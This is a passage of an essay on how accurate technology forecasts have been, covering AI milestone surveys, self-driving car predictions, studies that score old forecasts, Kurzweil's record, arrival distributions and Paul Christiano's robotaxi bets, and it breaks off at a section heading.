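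In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird found each of these cases weaker than it sounds. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent, and things with a ten percent chance happen fairly often. Wilbur Wright made his prediction in private and described it years later, when it made a good story, and he may only have been venting his frustration. The exact date of Szilard's idea is disputed, as Ord acknowledges in a footnote. Ord also notes that Szilard went looking for a chain reaction partly because Rutherford's confidence had annoyed him, which Aird thinks makes the failure less surprising. A reader's reply seems right that this makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected to provoke the discovery.

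Aird's more important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose cases that supported their point, just as people who list failed predictions about self-driving cars do. Ord and Yudkowsky could have found four such cases whether experts' forecasts were wrong 1 percent of the time or 99 percent.

One answer is that flight and nuclear weapons belong to a small group of important inventions. If both are among the hundred most important, at least two in a hundred took most of the world by surprise. That is enough to support Ord's advice, which Aird shares, that nobody should risk lives on an expert's confident denial. It doesn't show whether forecasters predict dates that are too late more often than too early. Testing that requires choosing the questions before anybody knows the answers.

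### Forecasts of AI that came out late

In 2016, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. She repeated the questions in 2022 with a mostly new group. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared both sets of answers with what had happened by 2023. He used each group's median estimate of the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached.

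The first group did well. By Alexander's count, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, usually by only a few years. The second group did badly, as all nine milestones he could score came earlier than they expected, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. The table compares some of the answers with events up to late 2026.

| Milestone | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2022 | When AI reached it |
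|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |
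| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Some of the second group's errors were about what programs could already do. In 2022, the researchers expected a program to beat leading poker players in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. They also misjudged future progress. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five of the milestones, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

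The mathematics rows show the largest errors. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been unsolved since 1991. The first group's predictions were about 26 years too late for the contest and 40 years too late for new theorems. The second group's prediction for the contest was only about two years too late.

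Experienced forecasters were also too cautious about mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in the subject gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. A year later, the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies' systems had earned full marks. Events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so this result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but they erred in the same direction as the researchers did in 2022.

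Metaculus's estimates for general AI, which moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, are harder to score, because 2049 was too late only if general AI comes well before then. The way these estimates moved is still worrying. On an easier version of the question, Alexander found that the forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It dropped again in April 2022, when Google published results for a language model called PaLM. Commenters on the site explained that PaLM had confirmed a pattern they already knew, in which models improved predictably as companies used more computing power to train them. They had apparently given that pattern too little weight before PaLM.

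### Answers that stay the same distance away

Alexander suspects that many of the researchers were naming a period that sounded reasonable. The writer Charles Platt had noticed that forecasters always seemed to put human-level AI about 30 years away. In the six years between Grace's two surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, which is about halfway between Platt's pattern and a fixed date.

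This habit can make forecasts too early or too late. Someone who always answers "six years" will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer is one year early and the second is five years late, although the person reasoned the same way both times. Musk has kept his date for self-driving cars about a year away since 2018, and has been too early every time. The researchers kept some of their dates several years away while AI was reaching the abilities they were forecasting. Doubling the horizon would have improved Musk's forecasts but made the researchers' worse.

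The wording of a question can also matter more than any such correction. Grace asked the first group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138, 77 years later, although she had meant the two questions to be equivalent. Adding ten years to a forecast achieves very little when the wording of the question can change it that much.

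Alexander also warns that people who learn that AI forecasts are unreliable tend to conclude that the truth must lie on the side they already preferred. Some decide that AI will come later than forecast because forecasters fall for hype, while others decide that it will come sooner because forecasters are slow to notice change. Both biases exist, but many forecasters have already tried to allow for them, so a reader who corrects for only one may be repeating a correction the forecaster already made.

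### Counting obstacles and counting routes

A plan with many steps usually runs late, because any step can cause a delay. A forecaster who knows this may list every obstacle, estimate the chance of overcoming each one, and multiply the chances together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that could perform nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Its ten conditions include a 60 percent chance that someone finds the necessary algorithms, a 16 percent chance that running them becomes cheap enough, and a 70 percent chance of avoiding a disruptive war. Multiplying all ten gives a 0.4 percent chance of such AI by 2043.

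Nobody can score this forecast until 2043, but small errors in its ten probabilities can change the result greatly. Multiplying ten probabilities of about 58 percent would give the same result. If each were 75 percent, the result would be 5.6 percent, fourteen times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives low odds. They reply that each of theirs assumes success in the earlier steps, as it should, and that their steps are general enough to cover different ways of building such AI.

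It is hard for forecasters to know whether they have considered every way to build a technology, as Rutherford's remark about protons shows. Suppose there are five independent routes to a machine and each has a 20 percent chance of working by some date. The chance that at least one will work is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A forecaster who knows of only two of the routes would put it at 36 percent. Most people leave out some routes, which makes their forecasts too late, and some steps, which makes them too early, so nobody can know in advance which way to adjust.

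In 2016, Allyn-Feuer wrote that rare situations would keep Level 4 cars from being commercialized, or nearly commercialized, by 2021. As worded, this forecast was too pessimistic, because Waymo was selling driverless rides in Level 4 cars in Chandler in October 2020. He was right about the carmakers he was answering, however. He counts the forecast as correct and offers his record on cars as evidence of good judgment.

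### Why driving came late and mathematics came early

In 2016 researchers expected machines to fold laundry about 30 years before they matched the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. They seem to have judged each task partly by how hard people find it. Most adults can fold a shirt or learn to drive, while very few can solve a Putnam problem. But what makes a task hard for people is often not what delays a machine. Driving and mathematics differ in several ways that help explain why forecasts made in the same decade were too early for self-driving cars and too late for mathematics.

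The most important is whether anyone can check the machine's work before using it. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in only 5 percent of its attempts, and a proof-checking program rejects all the wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. Now suppose a car handles each junction correctly 95 percent of the time. Its chance of getting through 100 junctions without a mistake is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The car is right nineteen times as often as the mathematics system, but it is useless without a driver, because nobody can discard its bad turns before it makes them. (Attempts at a proof are not really independent, since a problem that defeats a system once may defeat it every time, but the advantage of being able to try again is still large.)

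Programming lies between the two. Engineers can test new code, reject it, or go back to the previous version, but tests find only the faults someone thought to look for. A mistake that the tests catch wastes a little computing time, while a driving mistake can kill someone within a second. A company therefore needs far more evidence to remove the driver than to offer a programming tool to professionals who will review the results.

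Machines can also practice mathematics and programming much faster than driving. A company can have a model attempt thousands of problems at once, score the answers automatically, and train it on the correct ones. The hundred test cars in RAND's calculation would cover 60,000 miles a day, so an event that happens once every 100 million miles would take more than four and a half years, on average, to occur. Simulation helps, but only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

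A self-driving car is also limited by its onboard computer. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 95 feet in a second, so it has to react quickly, using a computer that fits in the vehicle and runs on its power. It can't depend on a distant data center for urgent decisions, because the connection may fail. A system working on a proof, by contrast, can use a data center for hours. Mathematics and programming therefore benefited much more than driving when researchers found that models did better if they spent longer on a problem.

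Finally, a company does not usually need a permit to publish a proof or sell a programming assistant. ChatGPT was open to the public on the day OpenAI announced it, whereas Waymo needed permission from two California agencies before it could charge for driverless rides in the state.

Part of the contrast comes from what people were predicting. A gold medal is a first demonstration, but Lyft's president promised widespread use, with most of the company's rides being autonomous. If a demonstration is enough, self-driving cars arrived in 2015, when Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin. But this can't be the whole explanation, because by late 2026 AI was also in widespread use among programmers and was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

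### Whether other work is more like driving or mathematics

Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, argues that driving is a poor guide to other work because it depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most of a drive is easy for a person of ordinary ability. The hard part is staying reliable for hundreds of thousands of miles and reacting correctly in the rare second when something goes wrong. A machine could plan or reason better than people and still be worse at this. If most jobs depend more on ability than on constant reliability, AI could take over much of that work before it could drive everywhere.

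One reply is that rare failures can be serious in other jobs too. A nurse can give the wrong dose, a programmer can delete a company's records, and an accountant can miss a fraud that ruins a client. An AI system that is right 99 percent of the time may be impressive in a trial but unacceptable in any of these jobs. Someone who predicted from the trial that these jobs would soon be automated would repeat the mistake people made after a smooth ride in a test car.

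The reply is right about the failures, but many of these jobs also allow time to catch them. A pharmacist can check a prescription before the patient takes the medicine, and a programmer can test a change on a copy of the records. Driving allows almost no time for such checks. It therefore makes more sense to compare tasks than whole occupations. Drafting a contract for a lawyer to review resembles mathematics in this respect, while moving a client's money without review is closer to driving. A forecaster could reasonably expect drafting to be automated first, even if the same person does both tasks.

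## What large collections of scored forecasts show

To measure how often forecasters get dates wrong, researchers have taken whole lists of old forecasts and scored every entry they could check. Stories about Ernest Rutherford or Elon Musk can't show this, because writers chose those stories for being memorable.

A well-known list in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade all 100. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did something similar with military equipment that writers in the 1990s had expected by 2020.

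Two more studies come from one American consulting firm. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored technology forecasts that named a year. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy.

| Study | Forecasts | Who scored them | What counted as correct | Result |
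|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one 1967 book | Eight people with scientific backgrounds | An average grade of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | The firm's analysts | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | The firm's analysts | The same | 35% |
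| Kott and Perconti | 81 from five sets of publications | Ten senior US Army scientists | The equipment existed by 2020 | 76%, counting partial credit |

These percentages can't be ranked, because the studies used different tests. Kott and Perconti compare their 76 percent with the 14 percent for long horizons and conclude that long-range forecasts can be quite accurate. But under their rule, a 1995 forecast that a weapon would arrive in 2020 counts as entirely correct even if the weapon was on sale by 2001. The consulting firm would have marked the same forecast wrong, because the weapon came 19 years early.

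### Accuracy at longer horizons

The firm's rule allows an error of 30 percent of the horizon in either direction. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 counts as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The allowance is about seven months each way for a forecast made two years ahead, and nine years each way for one made thirty years ahead. If forecasters' errors grew in proportion to the horizon, the share of correct forecasts would be the same at every horizon.

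Fye and colleagues found that the share of correct forecasts was much lower at long horizons, even after this extra allowance. Mullins found no such decline. In her study, 34 percent of forecasts were correct at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years, and 36 percent beyond that. She also included forecasts about population and other subjects, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the share correct for technology forecasts alone was similar, at 37 percent.

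The choice of documents may explain it. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), chose them himself. According to his review of the evidence, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he looked for authors who had put substantial effort into their forecasts and were writing for a demanding audience. Even among these documents, accuracy varied widely. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were correct, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 RAND report. Replacing a few documents could easily have changed the result for a whole range of horizons. The earlier study also left out forecasts made more than 20 years ahead, which make up most of Mullins's collection.

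Mullins could check only 435 of the 761 forecasts that seemed clear enough to score, and 152 of those were correct. The true share of correct forecasts would be 20 percent if all the unchecked ones were wrong and 63 percent if they were all right. It is probably not near either extreme, but the range is wide enough that a difference of a few percentage points between time horizons means little.

Kott and Perconti describe two smaller tests with better results. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time. TechCast, a project that predicts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries, reported average errors of only one to three years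 at ten-year horizons. It apparently relied on experts' opinions to decide when a technology had reached that level, so the scoring could have been generous.

The studies disagree on whether long-range forecasts are worse relative to their length. But both of the firm's studies suggest that the error in years grows with the horizon, since even Mullins's steady success rate depends on allowing longer forecasts a larger error. Under this rule, a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years and still count as correct, which is too large an error for anyone who has to choose a year.

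Both studies also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. This is surprising given how many forecasts for self-driving cars were too early, but the method probably misses some forecasts of this kind. When a forecast's date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the error in years can't be calculated yet, so the forecast is left out of the average. The average delay in Musk's promises has the same problem.

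### When a late forecast counts as correct

One forecast in Mullins's collection, made in 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 327 in 1972 and about 370 in 2000, and it reached 380 around 2005. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on how much error the scoring rule allows.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| True by the stated date | Wrong |
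| True within 30 percent of the horizon, or 8.4 years | Right |
| The same rule, if someone had made the forecast in 1990 | Wrong, because the allowance is only 3 years |
| True at some point | Right |
| Partial credit for the share of the predicted rise that had happened by 2000 | About 0.8 |

The verdicts would be the same if the concentration had taken until 2008, eight years late. Under the firm's rule, a forecast that misses by that much is right if it was made 28 years ahead but badly wrong if it was made ten years ahead.

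A proportional allowance is reasonable because it separates Honda's near miss from Lyft's complete failure, which a strict deadline does not. But the allowance suits some users better than others. An organization that funds research may be satisfied if the technology arrives at all, while a company with a loan to repay in 2000 gains nothing from a market that appears in 2008.

Results are more useful when they show separately whether the event happened and how many years off the date was. Mullins recorded both, along with how much of a complicated forecast had come true. But her 35 percent figure combines the first two, so an event that happened ten years late counts as a failure, as does one that never happened. Fye and colleagues used the same combined measure.

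Albright's panel graded predictions from 1, for a remarkable one that had come true, to 5, for a ridiculous one (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). A good prediction got a 2, and one that might still come true got a 3, for "not yet". But averaging the grades loses the distinction between predictions that had come true and those that might still do so. If four panelists gave a prediction a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, its average would be 2 and it would count as accurate, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit for equipment that did some of what the forecaster described, but they didn't measure how early or late the equipment arrived.

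Some forecasts have no arrival date to score. Open Philanthropy criticizes Mullins's study for treating nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, someone predicted which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The prediction was correct, but the stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the analysts marked it as wrong by 13 years. Someone else predicted in 1978 that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The real figure was 58.5 percent, a fairly small error, but the analysts marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, five years early.

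The method sometimes erred in the other direction. The analysts gave an error of zero years to many forecasts that had no arrival date, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it, though he thinks others could score its forecasts by a better method.

### Which technologies are easier to forecast

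Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but in every other field fewer than about 50 percent were. The panel rated satellites that broadcast directly to people's homes and widespread business use of computers among the best forecasts. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

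Military forecasts show a similar pattern. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for 38 forecasts about gathering, processing and disrupting information, and 0.65 for 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. A gap this large would appear by chance about 0.4 percent of the time if half-true forecasts count as correct, and about 3.5 percent of the time if they count as wrong. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets, which included lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

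Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable before 1967, and continued to do so. Forecasters could therefore estimate what people would be able to afford in 2000. They had no similar trend for hibernation. This fits Benedict Evans's argument about virtual reality, where cheaper parts gave forecasters a rough idea of how long to wait.

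Information technology forecasts may have scored better partly because of their wording. "Pervasive business use of computers" has no threshold, and large companies were already using computers in 1967. The sample was also small. The 100 forecasts covered nine fields, or about 11 per field, so 80 percent could mean nine out of 11. Still, the best-supported result in these collections is that information technology is easier to forecast. Two studies with different forecasts and different scorers found this, and Fye and colleagues found the same for computers.

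Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about robots and autonomous machines were more accurate than average, though their data couldn't explain why. Someone who read this in 2013 might have put more trust in the dates that carmakers were about to announce for self-driving cars. That would have been risky, because although a self-driving car depends on computing, its makers also have to prove that a heavy machine is safe around people, and they had no steady trend from which to predict how long that would take.

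Mullins found that, outside technology, forecasts about population were correct most often, at 41 percent, and forecasts about the economy least often, at about 19 percent. Population is easier to predict partly because most people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in other fields too, so the method may partly explain the low score.

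All these collections leave out inventions that nobody predicted. A writer who made three safe predictions and missed every other important invention would have a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army can suffer as much from failing to foresee an enemy's weapon as from preparing for one that never comes.

### How much depends on the scorer

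The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made hundreds of predictions about computing and its effects. He says he began studying the pace of technology because he noticed that inventions often fail by reaching the market at the wrong time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. In a 1999 book, he described what life would be like in 2009. By his own count, 102 of 108 predictions were correct.

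In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same book's account of 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. In a group of nine volunteers, 42 percent of the marks were true or weakly true. In a separate assessment that Malo Bourgon set up on Youtopia, a website for volunteers, the figure was 30 percent. Under a stricter rule, which accepts only what came true as written, 4 of the 59 predictions (7 percent) on a list that Wikipedia once carried were correct. That list also covers other years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but strictness clearly matters a great deal.

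Scorers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. *Assessing Kurzweil* counts this as two predictions. One volunteer said in the comments that they had marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for roads. Scored as a single prediction, it would be wrong. The second was also much easier to get right, since it required only that local roads stay mostly as they were.

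Another commenter asked how late a prediction has to be before it is wrong. Kurzweil had expected solar power to become competitive around 2010. The commenter said this happened in Spain in 2012 and thought it unfair to call the prediction a failure. The volunteers had no rule for such cases, so each could judge them differently.

Even the same marks can give different accuracy figures, depending on how they are counted. In a later exercise, 34 volunteers scored 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 12 percent of all their marks were "true", but volunteers often disagreed, and only 3 of the 105 predictions (about 3 percent) had an average mark that rounded to "true".

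Kott and Perconti report an average score of 76 percent for their 81 military forecasts, and 81 percent of the forecasts were at least half right. The share rises to 89 percent if a forecast counts as correct whenever it pointed to a field of research that is still active and promising. By that standard, a 1939 forecast of automated cars by 1960 would also have been correct. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague and removed phrases such as "it is possible" from the rest, so a cautious suggestion could count as a firm prediction. They worked for the Army's research laboratory and decided which marks to use when the scorers disagreed.

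A large number of predictions can also give a false impression of how much evidence there is. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed, one for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and they would almost certainly be right or wrong together. If the outcomes of any two predictions have a correlation of ρ, then n predictions tell us about as much about a forecaster's accuracy as this many independent ones:

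n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If Kurzweil's 172 predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, they would provide as much evidence as nine or ten independent predictions. Mullins's 435 forecasts came from 16 documents, an average of 27 each. If forecasts from the same document had a correlation of 0.1, the 435 would provide as much evidence as about 120 independent forecasts. Nobody has measured these correlations, but forecasts that rest on the same assumption about economic growth or computing costs will tend to fail together.

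### Whether experts forecast better

In Mullins's collection, forecasts that extended numerical trends were correct 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those that relied on experts' opinions. But almost all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so the comparison mainly shows that this one report did badly, not that experts in general forecast poorly. RAND's experts also had to predict inventions, while some of the trend forecasts concerned the growth of cities, for which past figures are a better guide.

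In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. He used the stated date even when the forecaster had described something slightly weaker or much stronger than human intelligence. The resulting dates were often fifty years apart, so most of the forecasters must have been badly wrong.

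Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular explanations for these dates. The idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The idea that AI always seems about 20 years away had weak support, as about a third of the experts had put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

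Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for reporting that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace later found that this result depended on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The result is therefore no evidence that AI researchers know as little about the date as other people. The finding that experts disagree widely with one another doesn't depend on that comparison.

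Armstrong and Sotala could not measure accuracy as the other studies did, because human-level AI didn't exist in 2012. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by then. Until an event happens, every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can tell which of the others are too late. A collection scored before then will always make forecasters look too optimistic, even if most of them turn out to be too cautious. Forecasts about self-driving cars had the same problem until the first services opened.

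Philip Tetlock's early research compared experts with other forecasters more carefully, though on politics and economics rather than technology. He asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of events in countries they studied and countries they didn't. On average, their estimates differed from how often the events happened by about 14 to 16 percentage points. This was true for both groups of countries, whether the forecast looked one or two years ahead or further. Specialists were slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones in the countries they studied, but only in the shorter forecasts.

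Most of the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's results looked only three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when he published the results in 2005. Open Philanthropy reports that accuracy declined less than Muehlhauser had expected from the common claim that this research proves experts do no better than chance after five years.

A person's forecasting record may be a better guide to their accuracy than their knowledge of the subject. In Tetlock's later tournaments, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at picking the more likely outcome roughly a year before a question closed. The superforecasters did much better than chance, and they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Most of the questions had horizons of six months or less, though, and a technology forecast often has to look ten or twenty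 years ahead.

These results give little reason to trust a date just because an expert named it, but they don't justify ignoring experts either. Some people in the industry thought Paul Christiano's bet on robotaxis was far too optimistic. They were right, and they knew about obstacles that he didn't. Large collections of forecasts rarely record what a forecaster knew, so they can't show when that kind of knowledge helps.

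### Why the evidence is thin

Muehlhauser looked for a study that avoided these problems and covered a large, varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found none. Open Philanthropy gives several reasons, beginning with vague wording. RAND's 1964 report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. It also predicted a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This prediction could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

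Some forecasts seem to describe something that already existed. The same report forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins says her analysts assumed in such cases that they had probably misunderstood the forecast. Precise forecasts can also become hard to check as the world changes. Some in her collection concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast date, and others used economic measures that were no longer widely used.

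Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so they are hard to score. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did well if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but was badly overconfident if they gave each 90 percent. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of their 100 innovations was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they were very overconfident, since only about 45 did.

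A second list supports the harsher reading over a weaker one, in which they meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a good chance of arriving. Muehlhauser points out that they followed the main list with 25 innovations they considered less likely, at even odds "give or take a factor of five", which covers chances from about 17 to 83 percent. The 100 innovations on the main list should therefore have had chances above 83 percent.

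It is also hard to know how difficult the forecasts were. A forecaster could be right nearly all the time by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To judge whether Kahn and Wiener had unusual insight, researchers would need to know what other informed people expected in 1967, or how well simply extending existing trends would have done. Mullins compared the forecasts she studied with random guesses and found them more accurate, but Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing, partly because it treats every forecast as a guess about a date.

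These collections include only forecasts that someone published, kept and worded clearly enough to score. The researchers didn't pick forecasts for having failed, as people who list broken promises about self-driving cars do, but forecasters who expected little to change may never have written that down. Forecasters who did publish often had little reason to be careful about accuracy, because even for the most prominent long-range studies, Muehlhauser found no sign that the authors or their funders ever went back to check the forecasts.

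The obvious remedy is to collect precise forecasts now and score them later, but testing ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's staff write down forecasts with probabilities when they recommend grants. Many are still too imprecise to score, because the things that matter most to a grant are very hard to define and staff write the forecasts quickly.

When a question depends on a term that can't be defined precisely, naming a judge in advance can help. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a Metaculus question about whether certain companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their new nuclear devices generated excess heat. The question named two people to judge the evidence and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Forecasters then had to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics. Rodney Brooks, who scores his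 own predictions about self-driving cars, could have named two outsiders in 2018 to decide whether a taxi that sometimes gets remote help counts as driverless.

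## Stating a date as a range of probabilities

Forecasters can assign a probability to each year in which a technology might arrive, and to the possibility that it never will, instead of naming a single year or saying "someday." These probabilities form an arrival distribution, which readers can use to find the chance that the technology will arrive by any date that matters to them.

The table shows what a forecaster might have written at the start of 2016 about driverless taxis in ten American cities. The numbers are only an example.

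| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 10% | 10% |
| 2020–2022 | 20% | 30% |
| 2023–2025 | 20% | 50% |
| 2026–2030 | 15% | 65% |
| 2031–2040 | 15% | 80% |
| 2041 or later | 10% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

Under this forecast, a company that needs the taxis by the end of 2030 has a 65 percent chance of getting them. The chance that they arrive between the start of 2023 and the end of 2030 is 65 − 30, or 35 percent. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, is the end of 2025. If the forecaster spreads each period's chance evenly over its years, the chance reaches 25 percent in early 2022 and 75 percent in late 2037. It never reaches 95 percent, because the forecaster assigned a 10 percent chance to "never".

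This forecaster gave 2025 itself a chance of only about 7 percent, but a reporter who asked for a single year would probably print 2025.

### How the median moves

When a period passes without the technology, the forecaster deletes it and scales up the rest until everything again adds up to 100 percent. If F(t) is the original chance of arrival by date t, then

P(arrival by T | not yet by t) = (F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

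This is the same reasoning as in the earlier formula for learning from a wait, applied to every date at once. It moves the median later each time.

| Still waiting at the end of | New median | New chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | End of 2025 | 10% |
| 2019 | Late 2027 | 11% |
| 2022 | End of 2030 | 14% |
| 2025 | Late 2037 | 20% |

So a forecaster whose date keeps moving is not necessarily making excuses. The forecaster here could have published the second table in 2016, along with the first. But Elon Musk usually gave only a date for Tesla's self-driving cars, so nobody can tell how much of the slippage he should have expected and how much came from bad news.

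The second table assumes that the forecaster learns only that the taxis have not arrived. But by the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers in several cities and preparing to open more. A forecaster who ignored this would have named late 2037, and Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area about two months after that forecast.

Being less sure when a technology will arrive means widening the distribution, which can make an early arrival more likely as well as a late one. People who feel very unsure sometimes mistakenly put the median far away instead, because that seems modest. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines someone whose median estimate for human-level AI is 50,000 years away. That forecast implies about 99 percent confidence that nobody will build it in the next 1,000 years.

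### Christiano's bets

In *Self driving car bets*, Paul Christiano (2023) writes that he made about a dozen bets, at even odds, that robotaxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, between 50 and 60 percent by the middle of 2017, and below 50 percent by 2018.

If he was right about the 60 percent, a $100 bet at even odds would earn him only $20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). He mainly wanted to put his position on record and to test his general view that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident that today's limitations will last.

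Accepting a bet against an event at even odds shows only that someone puts its chance below 50 percent, which could mean 45 percent or 1 percent. Suppose Christiano had thought the chance was 30 percent and a skeptic had thought it was 10 percent. They could have bet at odds halfway between, with Christiano putting up $20 against the skeptic's $80, and each would have expected to gain $10. Christiano would still have lost, but only $20 instead of $100, and the terms would have shown much more about what both of them believed.

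In July 2023 he conceded. He thought that only Phoenix might have met the terms, starting in 2022. One reader offered up to eight cities where Cruise was operating or had plans, which was still short of ten. Another replied that many users in San Francisco could use Cruise's cars only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and in half the city, and that both companies had waiting lists.

Christiano wrote that he now preferred 30 to 40 percent because things take longer than people think and ten cities is a lot. His default guess was that events had gone about as well as he should have expected. The pandemic had set the industry back, but better technology could have brought the date forward.

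A reader then asked whether he would take the same bet again, at even odds, for July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was 2.5 years, or about January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Some of the old bets had also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and for that version his median was 3.5 years. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years but changed both within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take this as a sign of how stable the numbers were.

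### When the tenth city arrived

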